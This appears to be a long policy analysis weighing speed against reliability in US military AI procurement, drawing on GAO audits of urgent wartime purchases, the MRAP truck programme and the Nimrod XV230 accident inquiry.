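| What the department measures | Timing | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| How soon a new model reaches the forces | Within 30 days of its public release | A primary criterion for buying models |
| Deployment speed and cycle time of the lead projects | Monthly reports | Progress reviews by the deputy secretary and the research chief |
| Use of AI systems, and their impact on missions | No date | Future money, and which systems the department retires |
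| Objectivity of a model's answers | Benchmarks by 9 April 2026 | A primary criterion for buying models |
| Use of AI in exercises and experiments | No date | Possible changes to an exercise's budget |

Nobody has to report a failure rate, the time an operator needs to correct a mistake, or the share of systems with current test results. The closest thing to a measure of quality is objectivity, which Hegseth defined mainly as the absence of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. A benchmark for truthful answers may also catch some ordinary errors, but it will not show whether an image model confuses ambulances with trucks.

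The 30-day rule leaves little time for testing, but some types of test fit more easily than others. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 missions without a failure. Computers can replay that many recordings in days, if someone has kept them and marked the right answers. A trial with analysts takes longer, and a trial over snow has to wait for winter. Frequent releases also keep making the evidence from field use out of date, as the monthly updates did in the earlier example.

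Hegseth's answer is that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". That is probably true on average. If it is also true of the tasks soldiers give them, the 30-day rule improves reliability, because a late update leaves a unit with the less reliable model. But a release can be better on average and worse at one task a unit depends on, and a buyer can find that out only by testing the model on that task.

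The usage measure connects most directly to operators, because Hegseth wanted market forces to steer resources. Decisions about what to fund and retire are to rest "principally" on usage and mission impact. This should work well against frequent faults. Analysts who lose their operating picture every few days will stop opening the program, and it will lose its funding. Rare faults and seldom-used controls will barely show in the usage figures.

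Two other parts of the strategy make usage harder to interpret. Commanders may lose funding for exercises that leave out AI, so some of the recorded use will reflect that pressure instead of the analysts' preference. Usage also depends on how many people have access, so an office assistant that three million people can open will log far more hours than a program that forty analysts depend on. The measure of mission impact could correct for this and could also include reliability, but Hegseth left its definition to the Chief Digital and AI Office.

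Hegseth also listed test, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring. He was referring to policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so tests that do not slow this work are not targets. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. It can therefore waive tests required only by department policy, but not the operational testing of major weapon programmes, which Congress requires by law. The office that oversees operational testing lost much of its staff in a cut that Hegseth ordered in 2025.

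Within 180 days, AI contracts had to permit "any lawful use". Hegseth wanted models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* links this to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop two of its safeguards. The clause gives commanders more control over the software, in that no supplier can forbid its use in a lawful mission. It may also remove a warning about lawful uses that a model handles poorly, since companies sometimes restrict a use because they doubt that their model is dependable enough for it.

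In the strategy's most direct statement about priorities, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues what its designers and users intend. If he meant this, he was ranking speed above controllability. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices and policies, as the strategy does elsewhere. The first meaning fits a sentence about the risks of military AI better, but the second is possible.

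### The reasons for speed

Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the United States must build on its lead. In his view, commercial models change so quickly that forces using a version months old will have outdated tools. He also argued that American advantages in computing, capital markets and combat data from two decades of operations bring no benefit until someone uses them, and that many of the barriers are left over from older information technology and older ways of fighting.

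He also argued that small teams that compete, put software in operators' hands and hear back within days will improve it faster than a central planner could, and can push updates faster than an enemy adapts. He treated early failures as part of the method because they speed up improvement. This is similar to RAND's argument for putting imperfect driverless cars on the road, and both depend on somebody noticing, reporting and fixing the failures. The strategy provides for rapid feedback and updates, and it requires modular designs in which the department can replace one company's component with another's. Those provisions make repair more likely than it was for the equipment that units bought in Iraq.

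Whether slowness is the greater risk depends on the update. In a hypothetical example, a brigade's current model finds 90 of the 100 vehicles that pass in a month and a new release finds 92, but a hidden fault could cut the new model to 20 for a month before anyone noticed. A month of testing would catch the fault, but the brigade would keep using the current model during that time. Skipping the test gains two vehicles if there is no fault and loses 70 if there is one, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below about 3 percent. If the current model finds only 60 vehicles and the new one 90, skipping the test gains 30 or loses 40, and it is worthwhile up to a chance of about 43 percent. Hegseth's ranking is therefore sensible for large improvements but poor for small ones, and a rule that gives every release the same 30 days does not distinguish between them.

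The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gives further reasons. Trump blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, dependence on single suppliers, and making it hard for soldiers to adopt the most advanced technology. He wrote that competitors were fielding AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. He also expected AI to protect American troops and enable precise operations that harm fewer civilians. If it does, delay harms the people on the road as well as the brigade, which weakens the argument that harm to outsiders always favours caution.

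Hegseth, Feinberg and Trump all wrote on behalf of "warfighters", but none of them cited a unit's request, a commander's priority list or a survey in which operators asked for newer models, shorter tests or fewer certifications. They may have had such evidence, since orders seldom list the consultations behind them. The orders show what the institution chose to reward, but not whether operators would have chosen the same if asked.

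### Assurance in Memorandum 11

The White House divided its policy into four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and they must test, evaluate, validate and verify it. This is a much stronger statement than anything in Hegseth's strategy, and it binds the Pentagon, which must align its policies with the memorandum and review them every year.

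The definitions are useful but general. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This omits how long the system must perform and how likely it must be to succeed, so the brigade cannot tell from the definition alone whether one failure in 20 missions is acceptable. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended conditions, and would cover using the desert model in the mountains. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. Trump did not specify whose ability. An engineer at headquarters who can withdraw a faulty model next week may satisfy the definition, but that does not help an analyst who cannot reject a mark in the next three seconds. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards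 given objectives, mostly concerns developers.

A good part of the assurance pillar concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can switch off or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An analyst may care a great deal about this, since a system that its maker can disable is not dependable. The ban on secret changes also helps keep test results valid, because testers cannot retest a system after an update they do not know about. But these requirements give the government control over companies, and an agency could meet them fully while its operators had no good way to correct the software.

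Agencies had until 3 October 2026, 120 days after the signature, to revise their procurement to bring in the most advanced models quickly. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to submit standard methods for testing AI by the same date. But White House officials then had to review the methods before publication, so faster buying could begin before the common tests were available. Trump also called for research on reliability and controllability and for an AI test range, both subject to funding from Congress, and for a curriculum to teach staff the limits of AI.

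Enforcement of the memorandum is loose. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies include assurance, so a company that kept delivering unreliable systems could in principle lose its contracts. But agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include operational imperatives, so the urgent purchases with the least assurance are also the most likely to qualify.

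Commentators mostly noticed the change of emphasis. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first, under the Biden memorandum that Trump rescinded, to putting speed of adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the new memorandum's commitments to civil liberties as "lip service". The new memorandum's wording on reliability is firmer than either description suggests, but its practical effect depends on whether the test methods set numbers that a buyer must meet or only procedures that a buyer must follow.

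### The autonomous weapons directive

The most detailed duties come from an older document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. Developers must rigorously check the hardware and software of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and test them realistically, enough to give confidence that they work as expected against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended; otherwise it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off.

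Under the directive, designers have a duty to the person using the weapon to make it controllable. After initial operational testing, any further change to the system also requires new checks that critical safety features still work. A weapon built around a commercial model would therefore need fresh testing whenever the model changed, while the January strategy calls for the newest model within 30 days. A company could meet both demands if it automated most of the retesting. Otherwise one of them would have to be relaxed. Because it is department policy, not statute, the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive the directive's testing requirements.

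Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review, though not the legal one, in cases of urgent military need. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the original version left the review's scope and purpose unclear and that some leaders in the department saw it as a barrier to autonomous systems. The 2023 update tried to clear up this confusion. If officials avoided useful projects because of it, the review delayed systems without making them safer.

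The brigade's software would probably be exempt from all these duties. The directive covers weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, and the software only marks vehicles in footage from a surveillance drone. Yet another unit may use those marks to choose what to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right and that the definition should cover it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update of the existing definitions. A wider definition would extend the testing duties to much of the software that analysts use, and would slow its delivery unless the department also built the means to test it quickly.

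Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The instructions for the update call for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with all four pillars. The drafters could therefore tighten the testing duties to strengthen assurance or loosen them to speed adoption.

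## Audits of urgent purchases in Iraq and Afghanistan

The Pentagon had already tried buying quickly on a very large scale during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Of the $76.9 billion in urgent spending that GAO traced for fiscal years 2005 to 2010, $40.4 billion went to a task force that bought mine-resistant trucks. Another $19.5 billion went to the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), the Pentagon's office for countering roadside bombs. Congress had heard that soldiers were waiting too long, so auditors mostly looked for delays and recorded much more about speed than about reliability.

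### How long the equipment took

In its 2010 audit, GAO examined 23 requests, of which 11 were joint, six came from the Army and six came from the Marine Corps. It chose them for variety, priority and visibility. Because the Pentagon's databases were too incomplete to rely on, GAO reconstructed the history of each request from documents and interviews. All but one led to equipment in the field within two years of a theatre command's endorsement. The exception was the Active Denial System, which drives people back with electromagnetic radiation.

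Finding the money was the main cause of delay in 11 of the 23 cases. Communications equipment for Afghanistan took 474 days, including 131 that officials spent settling which service would pay. A mobile explosives scanner took 509 days, including 293 that the Army spent moving funds from other parts of its budget. In seven more cases, the main difficulty was technical complexity.

GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) uses a more systematic sample. The auditors selected 28 of the 70 joint requests that the Joint Staff had approved between April 2008 and December 2010, including all 14 that would cost more than $100 million and 14 chosen at random from the rest. They dropped three, and the remaining 25 requests had produced 45 projects. Of the 30 projects with usable dates, 26 had reached their first units within two years or were expected to.

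That result is a little weaker than it sounds. Nineteen of the 21 completed projects had met the two-year limit, but GAO had only forecasts for the nine unfinished ones, and forecasts in this sample were often wrong. Nineteen of the 30 projects had slipped, 12 of them by at least three months. The two-year period also began only when the Joint Staff approved a request. In 13 cases from the 2010 audit, just getting from a written request to the theatre command's endorsement had taken between 6 and 446 days.

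GAO also sorted the 21 completed projects by type.

| What the project delivered | Median months from approval to contract | Median months from contract to first units | Median months in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing product | 9.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| A modified existing product | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Newly developed technology | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Existing products were the slowest to arrive, although they needed no engineering. Buyers had to find them, fund them and sign a contract, while all projects of the other two types built on work already under way. Most of the time buyers could have saved on existing products was therefore in administrative work, so cutting tests would not have saved much.

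Testing took up some of those early months, but in one case it kept soldiers from having to look for bombs with an inadequate detector. JIEDDO tried two detectors for buried bombs. Its first choice failed to meet the requirements, and engineers could not fix it quickly. The other, Minehound, also failed at first, but the Army Research Laboratory solved its problems. Partly because of these failures, funds arrived ten months after the task was assigned.

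In another project, the testers asked for three to four months but got eight weeks. That was enough time for roughly half as many trials, so a test with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate about twice as high. Some teams avoided this shortage of time by involving testers from the start and planning the trials with them.

Under a 2004 law, if troops had died because they lacked some piece of equipment, the Secretary of Defense could have an official waive legal requirements, including those on testing, that would needlessly delay its purchase. By the 2010 audit, the Secretary's office had used this authority only four times since fiscal year 2005. Formal waivers can therefore explain little of any lack of assurance in urgent purchases, and short schedules are the more likely cause.

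### What happened after delivery

The Army, Marine Corps and joint databases that GAO reviewed in 2010 had no information on how well the delivered equipment worked. Army policy was to close a request 120 days after the planned delivery date if staff had heard nothing, so a closed request did not prove that the equipment had arrived.

The Joint Staff had tried in 2007 to require feedback on joint purchases. Theatre commands objected that they had operations to run and that reporting on equipment was the services' job by law. The services replied that the commands should report because they were the users. The draft rule was never adopted, partly because of this dispute. The Army assessed its own purchases, and the Marine Corps was developing a similar process, but neither had a way to pass its results to joint officials in a form they could act on. Nobody was therefore pooling the reports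 on joint purchases that could reveal rare faults.

Even when a fault was obvious to users, buyers did not always hear about it. A joint request called for round-the-clock aerial surveillance to help against roadside bombs. The system supplied, Angel Fire, took almost a year to field, cost about $34.5 million, and worked only in daylight. It stayed in the theatre for more than 18 months. The users withdrew their request in December 2008, and the aircraft were then due to go home. Joint officials told GAO that the service in charge had not tracked the system's effectiveness and had sent no feedback after the first deliveries. The users' judgement was not at fault, since any unit would notice on the first night that the system did not work in the dark.

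A year later GAO sent a 46-question survey to the bodies that handled urgent needs. Most said they did not collect all the data needed to judge how their equipment was performing, and one described its data as largely anecdotal. Another office tracked how much of its equipment was fit for use but never entered the figures in the joint or service databases, because it thought the databases' managers were responsible for doing so.

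In 15 of the 45 projects in the 2012 audit, teams had trouble with training because units rotated in and out of the theatre, and the unit that received the equipment was sometimes not the one that had asked for it. Teams dealt with this by writing to commanders before they deployed, offering them training, or keeping a representative in the theatre, which 31 of the 45 did or planned to do. The teams looked after training on their own initiative, without a common rule.

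The people who wrote the requests also had little preparation for that. Officers at brigade level, where most urgent requests began, learned the procedure on the job. The more senior officers who reviewed the requests got an hour and a half of instruction on it in a 14-week course. Specifying that a machine must work in dust and come with a year of spare parts takes more skill than just requesting the machine.

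### Keeping, handing over or dropping

In 2011 the Joint Staff, the Navy and the Air Force had no policy on who decided what happened to urgently bought equipment once it was in use. The Army had a process, but it covered only equipment that someone had nominated. The Joint Staff's 2026 requirement for an assessment within six months fills a gap that existed for most of both wars.

JIEDDO did have a rule that gave it two years to hand each project to a service or agency, or to end it. Earlier GAO audits had found that it struggled with these handovers, did not know about all the department's work on roadside bombs, and had no criteria for choosing which training to pay for.

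Handovers were probably difficult partly because the ordinary budget took nearly two years from the start of planning to the first spending. If JIEDDO decided on a handover at the end of its two years, a service that had not planned ahead would have no regular money for upkeep for almost two more. To avoid this gap, the service had to budget for upkeep almost as soon as JIEDDO chose the equipment, before anyone knew how well it worked. The Defense Science Board expected the improvised programmes to lose out once the wars ended, writing that they "will not stand up to long-term budget battles".

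JIEDDO was also more careful than other sponsors at the start, taking a median of seven months to assign a project to an organisation, compared with one month elsewhere. Officials said that it often received problems with no obvious solution, such as detecting home-made explosives from a distance, and that it developed and tested a concept before handing over the task. Nobody recorded whether the resulting equipment worked better, so it is unclear whether the extra six months were worthwhile.

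The department did not compare similar equipment even where it would have been easy. The Army and the Marine Corps each used JIEDDO money to develop a mine roller, a heavy attachment that sets off buried bombs ahead of a vehicle. The Marine version cost about $85,000 and the Army's between $77,000 and $225,000. Officials disagreed about which was better, but the department never tested them side by side, and JIEDDO had no power to make either service adopt the other's.

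JIEDDO paid the Air Force to build a more powerful version of a directed-energy device that the Navy had already developed. Tests raised safety concerns specific to the Air Force version, which officials thought might make troops less willing to accept it. The Air Force put off fielding it after deciding that it would not meet requirements. The officials were guessing how troops would react, but their guess implies that users might turn down a more powerful system because it was less safe.

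### What auditors did not count

GAO counted days, dollars and offices, but did not tabulate how many requests mentioned breakdowns, spare parts or the ability to switch a system off. The joint request form had room for some of this information, so the files may show what units asked for. If a unit received a device without spares, the audit trail seldom shows whether the unit forgot to ask for them or an office left them out.

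The number of urgent requests does not show how much demand there was for new kinds of equipment. Army officials estimated that 97 percent of their urgent requests sought equipment that the Army already had and could move from elsewhere. Some of the shortages in this period were of tyres and batteries, and a soldier who asks for those is asking for upkeep. GAO does not report how many soldiers did so.

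The Defense Science Board recommended that users' acceptance of each system include an assessment of its capabilities and limitations. If buyers had done this routinely, there would be a record of soldiers accepting or refusing equipment after being told its faults. That would be better evidence, because those decisions would have been close to informed choices.

GAO also had no matching group of ordinary purchases. It could say that the deliberate process generally took two years or more, and sometimes decades, but not whether equipment bought that way broke down less often, needed fewer changes or came with more training. Poor upkeep in 23 urgent purchases is a problem, but it does not show that urgency was the cause.

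### The request for mine-resistant trucks

The truck programme, which bought Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), is the best documented of the urgent purchases. MRAPs are heavy armoured trucks with a V-shaped hull that directs mine blasts away from the crew. The Humvee, the standard light vehicle of American forces, is low and flat-bottomed, so it takes the blast directly.

The danger of mines to vehicles was well known before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Mines had caused 56 percent of American vehicle losses in Korea, 70 percent in Vietnam and 60 percent in Somalia, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). Rhodesia had built mine-resistant vehicles during its civil war, and South Africa had worked on them since the early 1970s. A 1994 report on the Somalia operation described the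 Humvee as a death trap against anti-tank mines, even with an armour kit, and recommended a formal statement of need for mine-resistant vehicles. Over the next nine years, the deliberate process produced no requirement, funding or purchases for such vehicles.

On 17 February 2005 the deputy commander of the Marine force in western Iraq signed an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. He cited combat experience and casualty data, and broke the number down by type, from 759 general combat vehicles to 58 ambulances. The inspector general's account of the request covers protection, mobility and quantities, but not breakdown rates or upkeep. The audit was investigating a delay, so the auditor might well have left out such details even if the request included them.

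The concerns about reliability came from reviewers in the United States. A Marine Corps working group discussed how to maintain the trucks, whether they suited a force meant to travel light, and how dependable the few already in Iraq were. Several officials told the inspector general that those trucks had problems in 2005 that sometimes made them unusable. The group also considered making the request non-urgent and sending it for research, but the latest surviving version of its paper recommended buying a limited number immediately.

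In June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps ordered the replacement of every Humvee in the theatre with the M1114, a Humvee with factory-fitted armour. The plan was to buy 1,809 for about $415 million. The general commanding Marine forces in the Pacific answered that the Corps needed more than these. The working group last briefed the Marine Corps' requirements council on the requested trucks in August and reported no difficulties. No council voted on the request, and a computer specialist closed the file in November 2006. The former head of the Corps told the inspector general that he had never meant his order to end work on the trucks.

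Fox News' *Pentagon Inspector General to Probe Delay in Mine Resistant Vehicle Deliveries* reports that Franz Gayl, a civilian Marine Corps official, accused the service of "gross mismanagement" in an internal report in January 2008. The Corps asked the inspector general to investigate allegations that a delay of nearly two years in delivering the vehicles had led to hundreds of casualties. The inspector general found no evidence of criminal negligence, but found that the command handling the request had failed to complete the required steps. Delays were not limited to this case. *Government Audit*, a post by the American watchdog group POGO, describes a government audit of 29 urgent Marine requests, in which identifying and approving a solution alone took about six months on average.

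The general who had signed the request told the inspector general that the armoured Humvee had met the threat of early 2005. He said he had been looking ahead to the enemy's next move and had expected the trucks in two to five years. The inspector general pointed out that the request was marked urgent and carried the highest priority. Whether or not he meant the request as urgent, the general's forecast was good. In the summer of 2006 insurgents turned increasingly to bombs under vehicles, where the Humvee was weakest. He had seen the need about eighteen months before it became pressing, as lead users do in von Hippel's theory.

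The Corps could have moved faster, as it had with an earlier, smaller order. Marines requested similar vehicles for engineers in December 2003, and 27 were in use by October 2004.

### Buying while testing

Marine commanders in Iraq asked again in May and July 2006, this time through the joint channel, for a total of 1,185 trucks. The first order, for 144, came in November, 21 months after the original request, and the first trucks came off the production line three months later. Sullivan (2009) reports in *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO's testimony to Congress on the programme, that in May 2007 Robert Gates made the trucks the Pentagon's most important purchase, with first claim on scarce materials such as armour steel, and that the requirement grew to more than 16,000 vehicles.

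The Marine Corps, which bought the vehicles, set minimal requirements and accepted only proven technology. It gave contracts to nine companies and promised to buy at least four vehicles from each. Two companies lost their contracts, one because it could not deliver its test vehicles in time and the other because its vehicles did not meet the minimum standard. The other companies' vehicles went through tests that grew harder in stages from March 2007 to June 2008. The last stage added stronger blasts and 12,000 miles of driving for each vehicle.

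The Marine Corps ordered thousands of trucks before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. By July 2009 manufacturers had built 16,204, and 13,848 were in Iraq and Afghanistan. Funding for production had reached about $22.7 billion, or roughly $1.4 million for each truck built. The armoured Humvees in the 2005 plan came to about $230,000 each.

Testers first checked whether a truck protected its crew, and later ran the long drives that expose mechanical faults. This order put one kind of safety, crew protection, ahead of reliability, which was sensible for soldiers whose main danger was bombs exploding under their vehicles. It also does not fit well with the idea that users want performance and institutions want safety, because the performance these users wanted was protection.

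The Army's evaluators rated every model able to protect its crew, but effective and suitable only "with limitations". The trucks were large and heavy, travelled poorly off roads, had restricted payloads and fields of view, and could not cover some areas close to the vehicle with their guns. Logistic support also fell short. Sullivan reported problems with reliability, handling and safety that led to design changes, repairs after production and new rules on how to use the trucks. A Pentagon report of June 2008 recorded 66 MRAP accidents in seven months. Nearly 40 were rollovers, which happened on bad roads and weak bridges or through drivers' mistakes.

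Soldiers in the field had noticed some of the limits. In a survey of more than 300, they were satisfied with the trucks overall and thought them well suited to convoys, raids and clearing routes, but not to patrols in cramped city streets or long off-road operations. Drivers would soon notice these faults in ordinary use. Sullivan does not mention any views from the soldiers on maintenance.

The haste caused the most trouble in maintenance. Buying from several companies sped up production, but it left mechanics with trucks of different designs, each with its own parts and procedures. The programme set up a central school to train them on several makes at once. In October 2009, more than two years after Gates's decision, nobody had projected or budgeted the long-term cost of keeping the fleet running, and the services were only then deciding where the trucks belonged in their forces.

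The fleet got many of its repairs. The programme office kept adding improvements and testing them, and the Pentagon bought an all-terrain version for Afghanistan, where the first trucks were too clumsy for the roads. Fielding early and fixing later therefore worked fairly well here. Sullivan thought that simple requirements and mature technology could be copied elsewhere, but not the top priority and nearly unlimited money, most of which came from supplementary appropriations. Repairs depend on that priority and money.

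So the institution can be faulted for letting a sound request lapse, and then for meeting it without planning how to maintain what it bought. There is little evidence against the users. They asked for protection and got it, and the surviving accounts do not show whether anyone asked them what they would give up for a truck that was easier to maintain.

### How many lives, and what became of the trucks

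The inspector general reported that Marines in MRAPs were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than those in armoured Humvees. Pentagon officials later estimated that the trucks had saved as many as 40,000 lives, 10,000 in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan. About 6,500 American service members had died in the two wars by the middle of 2012, so by that estimate the toll without the trucks would have been about seven times as high. This is hard to believe, because most soldiers whose trucks hit a bomb would have to have died in any other vehicle, and many soldiers survived such attacks in Humvees.

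The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan (not the Sullivan of the GAO testimony) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They called the programme a boondoggle in a 2012 *Foreign Affairs* article and published their analysis in *Defence and Peace Economics* in 2013. They used military data to follow Army units as their vehicles changed. Replacing light vehicles with medium-armoured ones saved lives in infantry units at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life. Their preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, the most they considered good value. Replacing the medium vehicles with the heaviest ones did not appreciably reduce deaths.

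The two sides measured different things, and both could be partly right. A truck may protect its crew far better in an explosion, yet the unit's deaths may barely fall if the enemy builds bigger bombs or attacks soldiers who are on foot, or if commanders send the trucks down the most dangerous roads. The ratio of four or five to one does not account for these changes. A study of whole units does, but it can miss a modest benefit because each unit has few deaths, and many factors besides its vehicles affect them.

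If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, the armoured Humvee was a better use of money than the trucks requested in 2005, at least until bombs began exploding underneath vehicles. The Marine Corps chose the Humvee and did not pursue the trucks. Even so, the users' request deserved a decision, which it never got.

As the wars wound down, the services kept some of the trucks and disposed of much of the rest. The Army broke up many in Afghanistan because shipping and refurbishing them cost too much, and the Pentagon passed others to allied forces and American police departments. Scrapping the trucks does not prove that buying them was wrong, but it does mean that part of the fleet never needed the decades of upkeep that a deliberate programme would have planned for. A cheaper plan covering only the likely length of the wars might have been enough.

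### The British record

Britain had its own process for quickly buying equipment to meet what it called urgent operational requirements. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, examined the process in *Support to High Intensity Operations* (2009), a report on the campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its findings resembled GAO's. The process had brought valuable equipment to the troops quickly, but units often had too few of the new vehicles to train on before they deployed, and spare parts and other support for some vehicles arrived later than the vehicles themselves.

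British funding worked in a similar way. The Treasury paid for urgent purchases from a reserve outside the defence budget, and the Ministry of Defence later had to pay for upkeep from its own funds or give the equipment up. The two countries had the same weakness despite their different procedures, which suggests that funding purchase and upkeep separately matters more than anything peculiar to the Pentagon. Like the American auditors, the British had no comparison group and examined a system of purchases rather than the history of a single fault. An accident inquiry, such as the one that followed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, is a better source for that kind of history.

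## Accident inquiries: the Nimrod crash and the Patriot shootdowns

An audit of urgent purchases covers many items in little detail, while an accident inquiry traces one failure back through the people who designed, requested, checked and used the equipment, sometimes over decades. The Nimrod had received an urgent wartime modification, so its loss is a natural place to look for harm done by haste. The American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, came from an ordinary programme and had been in service for 19 years.

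### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. The Royal Air Force (RAF) also flew it on surveillance missions over land. XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and his inquiry took two years.

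Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounted the Nimrod's last minutes. Within 90 seconds of taking on fuel from a tanker, the crew had two alarms, one for fire in the bomb bay and one for smoke. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure. Six minutes after the first alarm, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

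Fuel had touched a pipe carrying hot air at about 400 degrees. Whether the refuelling equipment was to blame depends on where that fuel came from. Enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators could only judge what was probable. In the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave ranked an overflow during refuelling as the most likely source, followed by a leak from a fuel coupling and, a distant third, damage to a coupling from escaping hot air. He rejected a coroner's different view of the source.

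### What the urgent modification contributed

The Nimrod gained the ability to refuel in flight during the 1982 Falklands War, when Britain needed to patrol seas thousands of miles from home. On 13 April the Ministry of Defence asked how quickly engineers could install and prove a refuelling system. According to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, a Nimrod flew with the new probe fourteen days later, and the system was cleared on 30 April. Brice (2022), writing for the RAF Museum, reports that staff searched museums and scrapyards for parts and that one refuelled Nimrod stayed on patrol for 19 hours.

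This demand was for range, a capability, and it came from senior leadership. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Nimrod Air-to-Air Refuelling Capability* records a paper on the subject for the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. Nimrod crews may have wanted the same thing, but the surviving evidence points to a committee in London.

The RAF knew that its haste had drawbacks. A history of the air campaign in an RAF journal, posted online by the Old Cranwellians, records at least sixty modifications to more than ten types of aircraft. Formal procedures were too slow, so engineers relied on "special trial fits", which made no provision for spares and engineering support in later years. They also took shortcuts and accepted lower safety standards. If no other events had come between these modifications and the fire, the case would be a clear example of an urgent demand causing deaths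 24 years later.

Haddon-Cave's list of causes does not support that version, because the design flaws he identified all came from ordinary work:

| When | What happened | Haddon-Cave's finding |
|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot-air duct between the engines | Design flaw |
| About 1979 | British Aerospace added a cooling pack, with more hot pipe | Design flaw |
| 1982 | Engineers fitted emergency refuelling equipment | Not among the design flaws |
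| About 1989 | British Aerospace fitted a permanent refuelling system | Design flaw |
| 2001 to 2005 | A safety review of the aircraft missed the fire risk | Best chance to prevent the accident, lost |

The refuelling equipment fitted in a hurry in 1982 still mattered, because it gave the RAF an ability that it chose to keep, and without refuelling the most likely source of the fuel would not have existed. But designers revised the hurried work seven years later, in peacetime, and Haddon-Cave faulted the revised version. They may have carried over a weakness from 1982, but if so, they had time to find it. Even without any refuelling equipment, a leaking coupling beside a hot pipe could have started a fire.

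### The safety case and the savings target

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, a documented argument that the hazards have been identified and brought under control. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team finished it, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

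BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot duct was in both groups. Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that the company deliberately kept from its customer how much work was unfinished. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the duct hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

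The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A long record without disaster is weak evidence about rare failures, and this record was weaker still because the permanent refuelling system had been in place for only about half of that time. The RAF had also begun to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s, over Kosovo and then Afghanistan and Iraq. The record included repeated fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. People got used to the leaks, probably including the maintainers and crews, who saw them most often.

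Operators had almost no part in the Nimrod safety case, though. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, had helped to write it and very few people there knew it existed. He wanted front-line crews and maintainers to have a major role in future safety cases. He agreed with the head of the RAF's Air Command, who had written that crews and maintainers knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety. The commander's reasoning is the argument from ownership in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

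Users' worries had reached the ministry earlier. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave's chapter on the ministry's reorganisations, quotes at length a July 1998 report on the Nimrod fleet by the RAF's own flight safety inspectors. They described low manning, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and steady or rising demands. Officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Ten years later Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from the rank and file at Kinloss.

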